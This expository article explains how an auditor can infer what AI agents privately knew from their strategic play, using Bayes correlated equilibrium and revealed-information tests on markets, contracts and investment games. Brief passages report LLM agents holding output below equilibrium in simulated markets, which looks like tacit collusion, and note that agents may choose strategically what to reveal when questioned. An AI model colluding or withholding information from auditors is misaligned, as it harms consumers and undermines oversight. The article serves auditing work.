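# Inferring an AI agent's private information from its play among other agents

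## What is an observer trying to learn when it watches an AI agent play?

AI agents are software systems, most now built on large language models (LLMs), that carry out tasks such as placing orders, bidding in auctions, negotiating and running other programs. Often several agents act in the same setting, and the result for each depends on what the others do. Game theorists call such a setting a game and the agents' choices their play. An auditor who watches an agent's play may want to know what the agent privately knew, such as whether a trading agent had seen a confidential report or whether a group of bidding agents all relied on one forecast. Economists faced the same problem earlier with firms and human bidders. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) worked out which patterns of behaviour at least some private information could explain.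 In *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, Miyashita (2026) worked out how much of that information an observer can recover.

### A market with private forecasts

Suppose many small producers sell the same good, and each uses its own AI agent to set its output for the day. The price equals demand θ minus the producers' average output A. Making x units costs x²/2, so the last unit costs x, and a profit-maximizing agent raises its output until that cost equals the price it expects. No agent knows θ in advance, but each has its own forecast of it. Demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and forecast errors are also normal, with the same standard deviation. An auditor records every agent's output and learns the true demand at the end of the day.

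Bergemann and Morris, as well as Miyashita, work with markets of this kind, where competitors set quantities. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) write in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that such competition is emerging in electricity markets, where LLM agents are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings.

Demand is the *state*, the fact that affects payoffs and that the agents are unsure of. An agent's forecast is its *signal*, meaning whatever it observes before acting. For an AI agent, a signal might be a document, a tool result or a message. The *basic game* consists of the actions, the payoffs and the prior over states (here, demand centred on 100). The *information structure* describes who knows what. Formally, it is the joint probability distribution of the state and all agents' signals, so it covers both how accurate each forecast is and how far the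 forecasts' errors are correlated. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction when it sorts research on LLM agents by players, strategies, payoffs and information.

A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal the agent might get. In a *Bayes Nash equilibrium*, each agent does the best it can given its signal and the others' strategies. In this market the best output is

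x = E[θ] − E[A],

where E stands for the agent's expectation given its signal. Take an agent whose forecast reads 112. Forecast errors are as large as the ordinary swings in demand, so the agent should move only half way from 100 towards the forecast, and it puts demand at 106. It still has to estimate what the others will produce. Suppose every other agent produces 50 units plus a third of the amount by which its own forecast exceeds 100. Their forecasts are right on average, so at a demand of 106 they would average 52. The agent's best output is then 106 − 52 = 54, which is also what the rule prescribes for a forecast of 112. The same check works for any other forecast. No agent gains by leaving the rule, and the rule is an equilibrium.

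Miyashita notes that in his normally distributed setting, this market has exactly one equilibrium for each information structure. This makes the auditor's task easier, because when an information structure allows several equilibria, agents with the same knowledge can produce quite different records of play.

### Uncertainty about the world and about the other agents

The agent had to estimate demand, about which it has *fundamental uncertainty*, and the other agents' output, about which it has *strategic uncertainty*. One kind of uncertainty can change without the other. Suppose that all producers instead buy the same forecast from one supplier, that it is no more accurate than before, and that it puts demand at 112. Every agent still estimates demand at 106. But each now knows that the others have the same forecast and will act on it, so all of them produce 53. Output falls by one unit because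 the strategic uncertainty is gone, even though the fundamental uncertainty is unchanged.

Expectations about others can include beliefs about what they believe. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022) point out in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* that in an auction, it matters what bidders believe the object is worth to them and what they think other bidders believe about its worth.

How much any of this affects an agent's choice depends on the game. Bergemann and Morris write the best action as

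x = r·E[A] + s·E[θ] + k,

where r, the *interaction strength*, measures how far the best action moves with the expected average action of others; s, the *weight on the state*, measures how far it moves with the agent's estimate of the state; and k is a constant. The market above has r = −1, s = 1 and k = 0. An agent that expects the others to produce one unit more produces one unit less, because their extra output lowers the price. When r is negative in this way, economists call the actions *strategic substitutes*.

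When r is positive, the actions are *strategic complements*, and each agent wants to move its action in the same direction as the others'. The standard example is the "beauty contest" model of Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Suppose AI analysts publish demand estimates and lose points equally for distance from the truth and for distance from the average published estimate. Then r and s are both one half, and an analyst that puts demand at 106 and expects the average estimate to be 102 publishes 104. An observer who sees only the 104 can't tell how much of it comes from each number, so an agent's reaction to others can hide what it knows about the world. Much of the theory deals with this difficulty, which disappears only when r is zero and the agent in effect decides alone.

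### The signal, the information structure and the goals

An auditor who sees an output of 54 might want to know the agent's signal, meaning the forecast it received on that occasion. If the agents have separate forecasts, this agent's was 112. If they share one, each produces half of its demand estimate, so an output of 54 implies an estimate of 108 and a forecast of 116. The auditor therefore needs to know something about the information structure to infer the signal from the action. Even then, the inference may be incomplete, because an agent with both a private and a public forecast responds to a weighted sum of the two, and many pairs of forecasts give the same sum.

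The information structure describes how accurate the agents' forecasts are across many occasions and whether the agents err together. An observer may care about this for its own sake, since a shared source of error can push a whole market the wrong way. It can also help predict behaviour. Miyashita's observer is a tax authority that is considering a change in an excise tax and wants to know how firms will respond, which depends on what they know. Bergemann and colleagues remark that a complete description of the information structure would require at least a distribution over the agents' infinite sequences of beliefs about one another's beliefs. They choose to predict behaviour under new rules without first identifying the information structure.

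An observer may also be trying to learn an agent's goals. Suppose the agents share a demand forecast and an auditor sees each of them produce 40 units. Competing agents would each produce that much if they expected demand of 80. Agents restricting output to raise their joint profit would each produce a third of their demand estimate, so they would produce 40 if they expected demand of 120. Both estimates are equally far from the usual 100, so the auditor can hardly tell from that day's output whether the agents are colluding or just expect low demand.

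AI agents may set low output. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had LLMs of the now dated GPT-4 generation set production and investment in simulated markets. Together, the models produced less than the equilibrium amount, and prices sometimes reached twice the equilibrium level. Each agent saw its own past decisions and the total output, prices and profits, but didn't know the exact market mechanism. Deshpande and Jacobson think misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the low output, because the same models chose well against opponents that always played the equilibrium or always made the best reply to the last round. Agents with the same data can also have different instructions. In an experiment described in Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, two firms' agents had the same market data, and the researchers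 compared a prompt full of phrases like "dominate competition" with a neutral one.

Some goals show up in behaviour far more clearly than others. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, assigned an LLM one of four motives (such as gathering wealth or avoiding risk) and one of nine moral outlooks, let it act in a grid world, and trained classifiers to recover both from its actions. The classifiers identified the motive 98 to 100 percent of the time and the moral outlook 34 percent of the time, where guessing would score about 11 percent. The test favoured the classifiers because they had trained on thousands of labelled episodes from the same LLM. Accuracy fell when a different LLM produced the behaviour.

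An agent's abilities may be private too. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies an AI whose available actions depend on its capability, when the designer knows neither that capability nor the AI's bias. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the problem over time. The agent's objective, capability, beliefs and information can all be private and can change, and the designer may not see its actions clearly either. For the observer, capability is part of the basic game because it determines which actions the agent could have chosen.

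### What the observer has to work with

A record may contain only actions, so that the auditor sees each agent's output but never learns what demand was. Sometimes even the individual actions are missing, as when an auction house publishes only the winning bid. The method of Bergemann and colleagues covers this case. Whether the state is observed can also depend on the action taken. In their labour-market example, the analyst learns what a worker could earn only if that worker takes a job. The auditor of an AI lending agent would face a similar limit, since only borrowers who receive a loan can repay it or default.

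A richer record pairs actions with states, showing how often each combination of outputs and demand occurs over many days. This joint distribution of states and actions is called the *outcome*. Bergemann and Morris assume the observer knows the outcome for individual agents. For several of his results, Miyashita needs only the distribution of actions at two known levels of demand, because average actions in his model lie on a straight line in θ, which two points determine. All of these results assume the distribution is known exactly. A real auditor has data from a finite number of days, so sampling error adds to any uncertainty that remains in the theory.

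Observers also differ in what they know about payoffs. A tax authority may know the tax and the demand curve, while a rival often has to guess at costs, and anyone may be wrong about what a developer told its agent to pursue. Their records may cover one game or several. If the same agents play under two tax rates with the same information, an observer can use each record to rule out some explanations of the other. Bergemann and colleagues build their method on this idea, so the method depends on the information staying the same when the rules change.

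### How an AI agent differs from a firm

Bergemann and Morris explain that economists rarely observe an information structure directly because it is "in the agents' minds" and may have no visible counterpart. A firm's view of demand, for example, may rest on a sales report, a conversation over lunch, and the instincts of a manager who has since left. By contrast, an LLM agent's developer can record what the agent receives: the prompt, the documents it opens, tool results, and messages. Experimenters can also construct the information structure themselves. Yao and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated session, with no access to another agent's prompts, reasoning, or private valuation, while a central coordinator collected the moves and reported the results.

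Outsiders seldom get access like this. One exception is a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that the access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A market regulator or a competitor will more often see only orders and bids. Even developers see only part of the information structure, because it covers every participant's signals, including those of agents that other companies run, while a developer's logs cover only its own agents.

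Even with complete logs, an observer can't be sure what an agent took from its inputs. The log may contain a long document when the agent acted on only one line of it, or on none. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether models could infer hidden facts from a game's history, such as an opponent's card in a simplified poker. They questioned the models and examined their internal states. They trace poor play to gaps between what a model has observed and what it believes, and between what it believes and what it does.

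An agent can also act on something that no log contains. Yao and colleagues did not tell their agents how much the other agents valued the good. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the others' payoffs resembled their own. An auditor who read only the inputs would find no information about rivals and might wrongly conclude that the agents had no particular expectations about them.

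An observer could ask the agent what it knows, but the agent's answer is also a strategic choice. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists among its research questions how increasingly strategic models will choose what information to reveal. Play is still useful evidence because it reflects the information the agent acted on. "Knows" and "believes" therefore refer here only to information that explains the agent's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI's beliefs as probability statements derived from a model of the world that accounts for its behaviour, and makes no claim about the AI's internal workings.

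### Which information structures are consistent with the observed play?

Given the record, a basic game and the assumption of equilibrium, the auditor can check whether any proposed information structure could have produced that record. The structures that could have done so form the *identified set*, which contains all values of the unknown that are consistent with the data and the assumptions. This set is a definite answer to the auditor's problem, but it often contains more than one structure. If the agents share a source in every structure in the set, the auditor has learned that they share one. If they share a source in only some of the structures, more days of the same record will not settle whether they share one once the distribution is known.

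The auditor can recover a signal from one day's action by doing the calculation under each structure in the set, which gives a range of possible forecasts. If the auditor is unsure of the agents' goals, it has to repeat the whole exercise for each set of payoffs it considers possible. Some payoffs will not fit the data under any structure. In the market above, competing agents must average 50 units over many days, whatever their forecasts, because their estimates of demand average 100 and their estimates of A average the true mean output m, so m = 100 − m. Agents that maximise joint profit average about 33. If an auditor assumes competition but finds a long-run average of 33, no structure fits, and the auditor has to give up the assumed payoffs, the prior or the equilibrium.

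## How much do a lone agent's choices reveal about what it knows?

When r is zero, an agent's choices depend only on its payoffs and its beliefs about the state. This is the easiest case for an observer, but even with a complete record of choices and states, the observer often can't identify what the agent knew.

### Two explanations of one record

Bergemann and colleagues use the example of a worker who decides whether to take a job. The same numbers fit an AI agent that receives one contract offer a day. A good contract earns 1, a bad one loses 1, and declining earns nothing. Good and bad contracts are equally common. Over many days, an auditor finds that the agent accepts three quarters of the good contracts and declines three quarters of the bad ones, which gives this outcome:

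| | Bad contract (θ = −1) | Good contract (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declines | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Agent accepts | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Bergemann and colleagues write α for the probability in each of the two cells where the agent chose correctly, so here α = 3/8.

The agent may have an all-or-nothing source of information. On half the days it learns for certain whether the contract is good, and on the other half it learns nothing. On the uninformed days, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so it tosses a coin. It is right on all the informed days and half of the others, or three quarters of the time.

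The agent may instead have a noisy source, a daily forecast that is right with probability 3/4, and always follow it. This produces the same table. The difference could matter a great deal to an auditor who suspects a leak of confidential information, because an agent with the all-or-nothing source is sometimes certain, while one with the noisy source is never more than 75 percent sure.

Many other explanations fit as well. The agent accepts only if it thinks the contract is at least as likely to be good as bad, so its probability that an accepted contract is good lies between 1/2 and 1. Three quarters of the accepted contracts are good, so these probabilities must average 3/4. Any mix of beliefs in that range with that average fits the data. The noisy source makes them all 3/4, while the all-or-nothing source makes half of them 1/2 and half 1. Similarly, the agent's probabilities for the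 declined contracts lie between 0 and 1/2 and average 1/4.

The same reasoning shows when the agent's record is enough to determine what it knew. If the agent is always right (α = 1/2), its beliefs when it accepts must average 1. No probability exceeds 1, so all of them equal 1 and the agent knew the answer every time. If it is right only half the time (α = 1/4), its beliefs must average 1/2, which is the lowest belief at which it would accept. All of them therefore equal 1/2, and the agent knew nothing. An agent that was right less than half the time would lose money on average and could do better by declining everything, so no information structure explains its behaviour.

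The conclusion that an agent knew nothing depends on the even odds and equal stakes, which make any information, however slight, worth acting on. Suppose the agent paid a fee of 0.6 for each contract it accepted. With the noisy source, the most promising contracts would earn 0.5 on average before the fee, so the agent would decline them all. Its choices would then be unrelated to the state, although its forecasts would be as good as before.

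More explanations fit the agent's choices if the auditor learns the quality of only the contracts the agent accepts. Suppose the agent accepts half the contracts, and all of those turn out to be good. The declined contracts may all have been bad, in which case the agent knew the state every time. But half of the declined contracts may have been good, and the agent may have been unable to tell which.

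### Why an action sets a minimum

The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard way to rank signals. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one signal more informative than another if, in any decision, an agent with the first signal can achieve anything the second would allow. He proved that this is always true when someone who sees only the first signal could imitate the second by adding random noise, and that the two conditions are equivalent when there are two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general equivalence that removed an earlier restriction to signals with finitely many values.

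By this standard, the all-or-nothing source is more informative than the noisy one. If a coin toss supplies a guess whenever the all-or-nothing source provides nothing, the resulting forecast is right three quarters of the time, but no processing can turn the noisy forecast into certainty.

Many pairs of signals have no ranking. If a source identifies the contract's quality on 40 percent of days and gives no information on the others, the agent chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, so in the original problem this source is worse than the noisy forecast. But with the fee of 0.6 it is better, because a contract that is certainly good is still worth accepting.

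An agent's action is a noisy version of its signal, because the agent chooses based on what it has observed, perhaps with some randomness, and has no other access to the state. Its signal must therefore be at least as informative as its action. The noisy source is exactly as informative as the action, so it is the *canonical information structure*, the simplest one that fits the data. This lower bound doesn't depend on the agent's goals, because its choices could not have tracked the contracts' quality this closely unless its information was at least this good.

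An agent's choices alone set no upper bound on what it knows. The contract example has an upper bound because the auditor also assumes that the agent wanted to avoid its mistakes. Under that assumption, the all-or-nothing source is the most informative source that fits the agent's choices, since an agent that knew more would have made fewer mistakes. If the agent accepted bad contracts on purpose, it could have known the quality of every contract.

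Bergemann and colleagues point out that with more than two states there may be no most informative structure, even when the agent chooses as well as it can. Suppose contracts can lose 1, gain 1 or gain 2. Of every ten contracts the agent accepts, four lose 1, four gain 1 and two gain 2, and all the contracts it declines would have lost 1. Perhaps it recognises the small gains but can't tell the two large gains from the four losses. Those six contracts break even as a group, so it has no reason to decline them. Or perhaps it recognises the large gains but can't tell the small gains from the losses, which also break even as a group. Under each explanation, the agent knows something that it doesn't know under the other. An agent that knew both things would have declined the losses.

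Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) show in *Rationalizable learning* that assumptions about how the agent learns can narrow the range. For instance, if the auditor knows that the agent gets one "good" or "bad" forecast each day, equally accurate for both kinds of contract, only the noisy source remains possible.

### Testing whether any information fits

Some records have no explanation in terms of private information. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, give a test for whether an agent updates its beliefs correctly and maximises its expected payoff on information that the observer can't see. The observer takes all the occasions on which the agent chose action a and asks whether it would have earned more by choosing some other action a′ on every one of them. The agent passes if no such wholesale switch helps:

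Σ P(a, θ) u(a, θ) ≥ Σ P(a, θ) u(a′, θ) for every a and a′.

Here P(a, θ) is how often action a and state θ occur together, u is the payoff, and the sums are over the states. This inequality is the one-agent case of obedience, the condition that defines a Bayes correlated equilibrium in games.

In the contract example, the agent passes the test. The contracts it accepts earn 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4 per day on average, while declining them would earn nothing. Accepting the contracts it declines would lose 1/4 per day.

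The test considers only wholesale switches, such as declining every contract the agent accepted, because the agent may not have been able to tell which of those contracts were bad. It could have made a wholesale switch whatever its signals were, so if it would have gained from one, it did not choose optimally. If no such switch would have helped, the canonical information structure explains the record.

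An agent can have useful information and still do worse than if it had ignored it. Caplin and Martin's 2011 draft considers a choice between two actions, here called left and right, where left yields the better prize 80 percent of the time. Suppose an agent picks left in 80 percent of the rounds where left is better and in 40 percent of those where right is better. Its choices clearly depend on which action is better. But it picks right in 28 percent of all rounds, and more than half of those choices are wrong (16 percent of all rounds). It wins the better prize 76 percent of the time, while always picking left would win it 80 percent of the time. The draft's inequalities also rule out a preference for the other prize. A natural explanation is that the agent gives too little weight to how often left is better.

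Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, with two equally likely states and equal rewards, the agent passes as long as each of its choices is right at least as often as it is wrong.

The test also requires a record of the states. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees only how often the agent takes each action. One of its examples is an analyst who knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the defendants granted or denied it would reoffend. In the contract problem, at least half of the accepted contracts must be good. If only 30 percent of all contracts are good, any acceptance rate up to 60 percent fits some information structure, but no information structure fits a higher rate. If the observer knows neither the payoffs nor the prior, any action frequencies fit, because the agent may have been indifferent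 among all the actions it took.

### Varying the options

An observer can learn much more by watching an agent make different decisions with the same information. Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, shows that the frequencies of an agent's choices can identify its information completely. In the contract example, an agent that believes a contract is good with probability p expects to earn 2p − 1 before any fee. If the fee is f, it accepts when p is greater than (1 + f)/2. At a fee of 0.6, it accepts only when it is more than 80 percent sure the contract is good, so its acceptance rate at that fee shows how often it is that confident. A negative fee, or bonus, leads the agent to accept contracts it considers less promising.

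| Fee | Agent accepts if p exceeds | Acceptance rate, all-or-nothing source | Acceptance rate, noisy source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 3/4 | 1 |

A single change of fee is enough to separate these two explanations, and the agent's choices at all fees from −1 to 1 reveal the distribution of its beliefs. The auditor doesn't need to know which contracts were good. Lu also uses the dispersion of choices to judge which of two agents is better informed. Better information spreads an agent's beliefs more widely, so the fees at which it switches its choice are more spread out.

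The fee also affects the agent's earnings. At a fee of 0.6, the agent still earns 0.1 per day with the all-or-nothing source and nothing with the noisy source. Bergemann and colleagues show that the agent would earn between these two amounts with any other information that fits the original record. They calculate such ranges by treating the old and new decisions as one linked problem.

Lu's result requires a lot of data. Doval and colleagues note that it assumes the analyst sees choices from every possible menu of options. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) adds that estimating even one choice probability takes many observations of the same person in the same situation, so researchers usually average over different people. This is less of an obstacle for a developer, who can run an AI agent thousands of times, but an outsider watching a market usually can't set the fees to vary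 the agent's options.

Lu's method, like that of Bergemann and colleagues, depends on the agent's information staying the same, which may not happen when the stakes change. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, re-examined several experiments in which people did perceptual tasks for different rewards. In one, participants judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 red and blue balls were red. The reward for a correct answer was a chance of winning a cash prize, ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Accuracy rose from about 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest. The participants' combined choices passed Caplin and Martin's test at every reward level, but the participants had acquired more information when the reward was higher. In another experiment, where people judged angles, there was no strong evidence that higher rewards improved accuracy.

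An AI agent that decides how many documents to open may open more when a contract is worth more. If so, an auditor who changes the fee to measure what the agent knows could also change what it knows.

### Tests on an image classifier

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied these ideas to CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects disease in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images, about 1.3 percent of which had a pneumonia label. The label is the state, and the network's action is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The payoff comes from the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. They trained the network about 400 times at each of three values of β, the weight the loss function puts on pneumonia cases, and averaged the predictions.

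A high weight makes it optimal to exaggerate. If the network's information implies that the probability of pneumonia is γ, the score that minimises its expected loss is

a = βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)).

With β = 0.99, close to the weight in an earlier version of the system, the formula turns a probability of 10 percent into a score of about 92 percent. Anyone who read that score as a probability would be badly misled, but an observer who knows β can recover the 10 percent. The network's scores followed the formula closely at all the weights, so the network passed a version of Caplin and Martin's test that the researchers call *loss calibration*.

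They also asked whether training picks the best of a fixed set of things the network could learn. If so, a network trained for one loss function should do at least as well on it as networks trained for the others, once the scores are properly scaled. But training with the lowest weight gave the best results on all three loss functions. For β = 0.99, it reduced the average loss from 0.01370 to 0.01365. The differences were small, but the researchers could reject the fixed-set model (p = 0.001). They could not reject a model in which the network behaves as though some things are harder to learn than others. Support for that model is less firm, since only 53 percent of their resampled datasets met its condition exactly.

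The incentives therefore affected both what the network learned and how it reported that information. An observer who knows the loss function can correct for the reporting, but can't assume that a network trained with a different loss function would have the same information. Changing a trained AI agent's instructions, by contrast, leaves its weights the same and can change only what it looks up or attends to. The agent's goals are also harder to determine than the classifier's, which the researchers set themselves and could write as a formula.

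## Which patterns of play can some private information explain?

Caplin and Martin's test compares a lone agent's choices with the state. When other agents also affect the payoffs, an auditor has to compare each agent's choices with the others' actions as well. Bergemann and Morris (2016) worked out this test in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. They call the outcomes that pass *Bayes correlated equilibria* (BCE) and prove that these are exactly the outcomes that some information structure could produce. A record that no information could explain for a lone agent can pass once the auditor considers the other agents.

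### Investing alone and with a partner

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, use a small investment game that would suit a pair of AI trading agents. Good and bad states are equally likely, and the agents decide at the same time whether to invest. With one choice of numbers, each agent's payoffs are:

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Invests alone | −1 | 0.5 |
| Invests along with the other agent | −0.9 | 0.6 |
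| Doesn't invest | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent with no partner invests in every good state and in a share b of the bad ones. Its good investments earn 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 per day on average, and its bad ones lose b/2. If b is more than 1/2, the agent loses money overall. It could have avoided the loss by never investing, whatever it knew, so no private information can explain its record.

A share of exactly 1/2 is possible. Suppose the agent gets a favourable report in every good state and in half of the bad ones. After such a report, the probability of a good state is 2/3. Investing then earns an average of 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, so the agent is only just willing to invest.

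If the agent has a partner that sees the same report, the two always invest together, so each earns 0.6 in a good state and loses 0.9 in a bad one. Investing is worthwhile as long as 0.6 is at least 0.9b, so b can be as high as 2/3. No other information could raise this limit, because the agent already earns the extra 0.1 every time it invests.

An agent that invests in every good state and 60 percent of the bad ones would lose 0.05 a day by itself, but it earns 0.03 a day if its partner always invests at the same time. An auditor who examined the two agents separately would wrongly conclude that neither was trying to make money.

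The limit also depends on how often the agents' mistakes coincide. The next table shows the largest share of bad states in which each agent can invest, if both invest in every good state. The last column is for a game in which investing together costs each agent 0.1.

| Investments in bad states | Investing together adds 0.1 | Investing together costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 67% | 36% |
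| Independent of each other | 64% | 39% |
| Together as rarely as possible | 62.5% | 40% |

A shared report lets the agents invest in more of the bad states when they gain from acting together, but separate reports let them do so when they get in each other's way. In the second case, an auditor who ignored the partner could make the opposite mistake and accept a record of 45 percent, which no information could explain.

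We can even infer something about one agent's play from the other's record. Suppose investing together adds 0.1, and an agent invests in every good state and 66 percent of the bad ones. That agent would lose money unless its partner invested with it in at least 60 percent of all bad states.

### The definition

Let a list the actions of all the agents, and let a₋ᵢ list the actions of everyone except agent i. Agent i's payoff is uᵢ(a, θ), the prior probability of each state is ψ(θ), and p(a, θ) is the outcome. In a game with finitely many agents, actions and states, p is a BCE if it meets two conditions. The first is obedience:

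Σ p(a, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0 for every agent i and all actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

where the sum is over the states and the other agents' actions. The other condition concerns the prior:

Σ p(a, θ) = ψ(θ) for every state θ,

where the sum is over all combinations of actions.

The auditor asks whether agent i would have got a higher payoff by playing aᵢ′ every time it played aᵢ, with the others' actions unchanged. Caplin and Martin's test is the one-agent case. The prior condition holds because information can't change how often each state occurs. If half of all days are good, half are still good whatever the agents are told.

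If there is only one possible state, a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The agents then have nothing to learn about the state, so their signals only coordinate their actions.

In the market with demand forecasts, agents can choose any output, and the obedience condition becomes an equation. An agent's output x must equal E[θ] − E[A], where both expectations are averages over all the days on which it produced x.

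An auditor may know that an agent had a certain signal, perhaps because a log shows a report in its prompt. The outcome then becomes p(a, t, θ), where t lists the known signals. Obedience must hold separately for each signal tᵢ, and the joint distribution of signals and states must match the one the auditor knows. The agents may also have information the auditor doesn't know about.

Suppose a lone agent in the investment game is known to get a daily report, "good" or "bad", that is right 90 percent of the time. The report is wrongly "good" in 10 percent of the bad states, and the agent may invest in all of those. When the report is "bad", further information could still lead the agent to invest. But good states with a "bad" report make up only 5 percent of all days, so investing in them earns at most 0.025 per day, which covers losses on 2.5 percent of all days, or 5 percent of the bad states.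 The known report therefore lowers the limit on investing in bad states from 50 percent of them to 15 percent. If the agent invests in 30 percent of them, it either ignored the report or was pursuing some other goal.

A weaker report may not help the auditor. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, a favourable report by itself would not persuade the agent to invest, and the limit stays at 50 percent.

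### Why these are the outcomes that information can explain

Bergemann and Morris proved that an outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) if and only if it results from a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure.

Start with any information structure P(t, θ) and any equilibrium, in which agent i takes action aᵢ with probability σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) after signal tᵢ. In equilibrium, the agent can't gain by replacing aᵢ with aᵢ′ after any signal that leads it to choose aᵢ. For each signal tᵢ,

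Σ P(t, θ) σ₁(a₁ | t₁) … σₙ(aₙ | tₙ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the states and the other agents' signals and actions. Now add these inequalities for all of agent i's signals. Summed over all signals, the product of P and the σ's is p(a, θ), so the result is the obedience condition. In other words, a switch that doesn't pay after any single signal can't pay on average over all the signals that led to the same action. The prior condition holds because every information structure for this game has the same prior over states.

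Conversely, for any BCE p, we can build an information structure that produces it. In each state θ, a list of actions a is drawn with probability p(a, θ)/ψ(θ), and each agent is told only its own action. If all the other agents do as they are told, agent i, told to take aᵢ, has exactly the beliefs about the state and the others' actions that the obedience condition uses, so it can't do better than to comply. Everyone complying is therefore an equilibrium, and its outcome is p.

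This second information structure is the canonical one. In the investment game, it is the shared report, which in effect contains only "invest" or "don't invest". The agents may have had long market analyses, but any details that didn't affect their choices can't be inferred from the outcome.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one equilibrium produces the record. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that reducing signals to recommended actions can add equilibria. In one of the paper's games, each of two agents has a target action that depends on the state. One agent, chosen at random, does better by hitting its target whatever the other does, while the other wants to hit its target only if the first does. If both know who has which role, the only equilibrium is for both to hit their targets. But if their signals reveal only the targets, each has to average over the two roles,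 and both missing is also an equilibrium. An auditor can therefore use the canonical structure to explain what the agents did, but not to predict that agents with only that information would do it again.

### Why the imagined mediator may know the state

Game theorists often imagine that a mediator makes the recommendations. In the proof, these recommendations depend on the state, which none of the agents knows. Older versions of correlated equilibrium, which Françoise Forges surveyed in 1993, let the mediator pass on only what the agents already knew. If the agents began with no information, such a mediator could coordinate them but couldn't make them invest more often in good states than in bad ones.

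In their 2013 paper, Bergemann and Morris concede that it seems contrived to start a definition with a mediator who knows the state, but they justify this because it gives the right set of outcomes. The mediator stands for all forecasts, documents and tool results together, any of which may be correlated with the state. If the mediator couldn't respond to the state, the definition would leave out outcomes that ordinary forecasts produce.

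Nobody has to know the state for this to work. Bergemann and Morris compare the mediator to a doctor who orders a diagnostic test. The doctor doesn't know the patient's condition, but the test result still depends on it.

Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, also describe the mediator as a metaphor. Their example is a central bank's weekly auctions of short-term loans. The auction rules are public, but an analyst has a much harder time modeling what the banks know and tell one another. The auditor of an AI bidding agent is often in the same position and can use BCE to avoid guessing. The definition above applies when agents act simultaneously, and Makris and Renou show that it has to change when agents act in turn.

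### What the auditor can test

If the payoffs are known, an auditor can use a record from one game to test only obedience and the prior condition. Every outcome that meets both conditions is consistent with optimal play on some private information, so a strange correlation or an apparently random choice in that record is not further evidence against such play.

When the record includes both actions and states, the auditor only has to put the observed frequencies into the inequalities. The investment game has four inequalities, one for each combination of agent and action.

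When the record contains only actions, the auditor must check whether any pattern of states would make it pass. In *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2018) write this check as a *linear program*, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Here the numbers are the probabilities of each state given each combination of actions. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, while finding the equilibria for a particular information structure is usually hard.

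Suppose the two agents in the investment game always make the same choice and invest on 80 percent of days. If a share g of the days they invest are good, obedience requires 0.6g ≥ 0.9(1 − g), so g must be at least 0.6. Good investment days must then make up at least 48 percent of all days, which is possible because half of all days are good. The agents could invest together on up to 5/6 of all days. A lone agent would need at least two thirds of its investment days to be good, so it could invest on at most 3/4 of all days. The auditor can therefore rule out a lone agent that invests on 80 percent of days, even if the auditor never learns which days were good.

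*Game, Set, Quantum* (2026) notes that the program's size grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million combinations of actions. But if the agents are interchangeable, the auditor only needs to track how many of them invest, which leaves 21 possibilities.

Because the conditions are linear, any mixture of BCEs is also a BCE. Tamer and colleagues use this to analyse auctions in which bidders may have had different information on different occasions. But if two agents used separate reports until June and a shared one afterwards, the record for the whole year would still pass an auditor's test. The auditor would have to compare the two periods to detect the change.

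When the data cover only a limited number of days, a record could also fail by chance. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (Han, Kaido and Magnolfi, 2024) develops a statistical test of whether agents knew at least a specified amount, and the test allows for such chance failures.

### Agents that pay for their information

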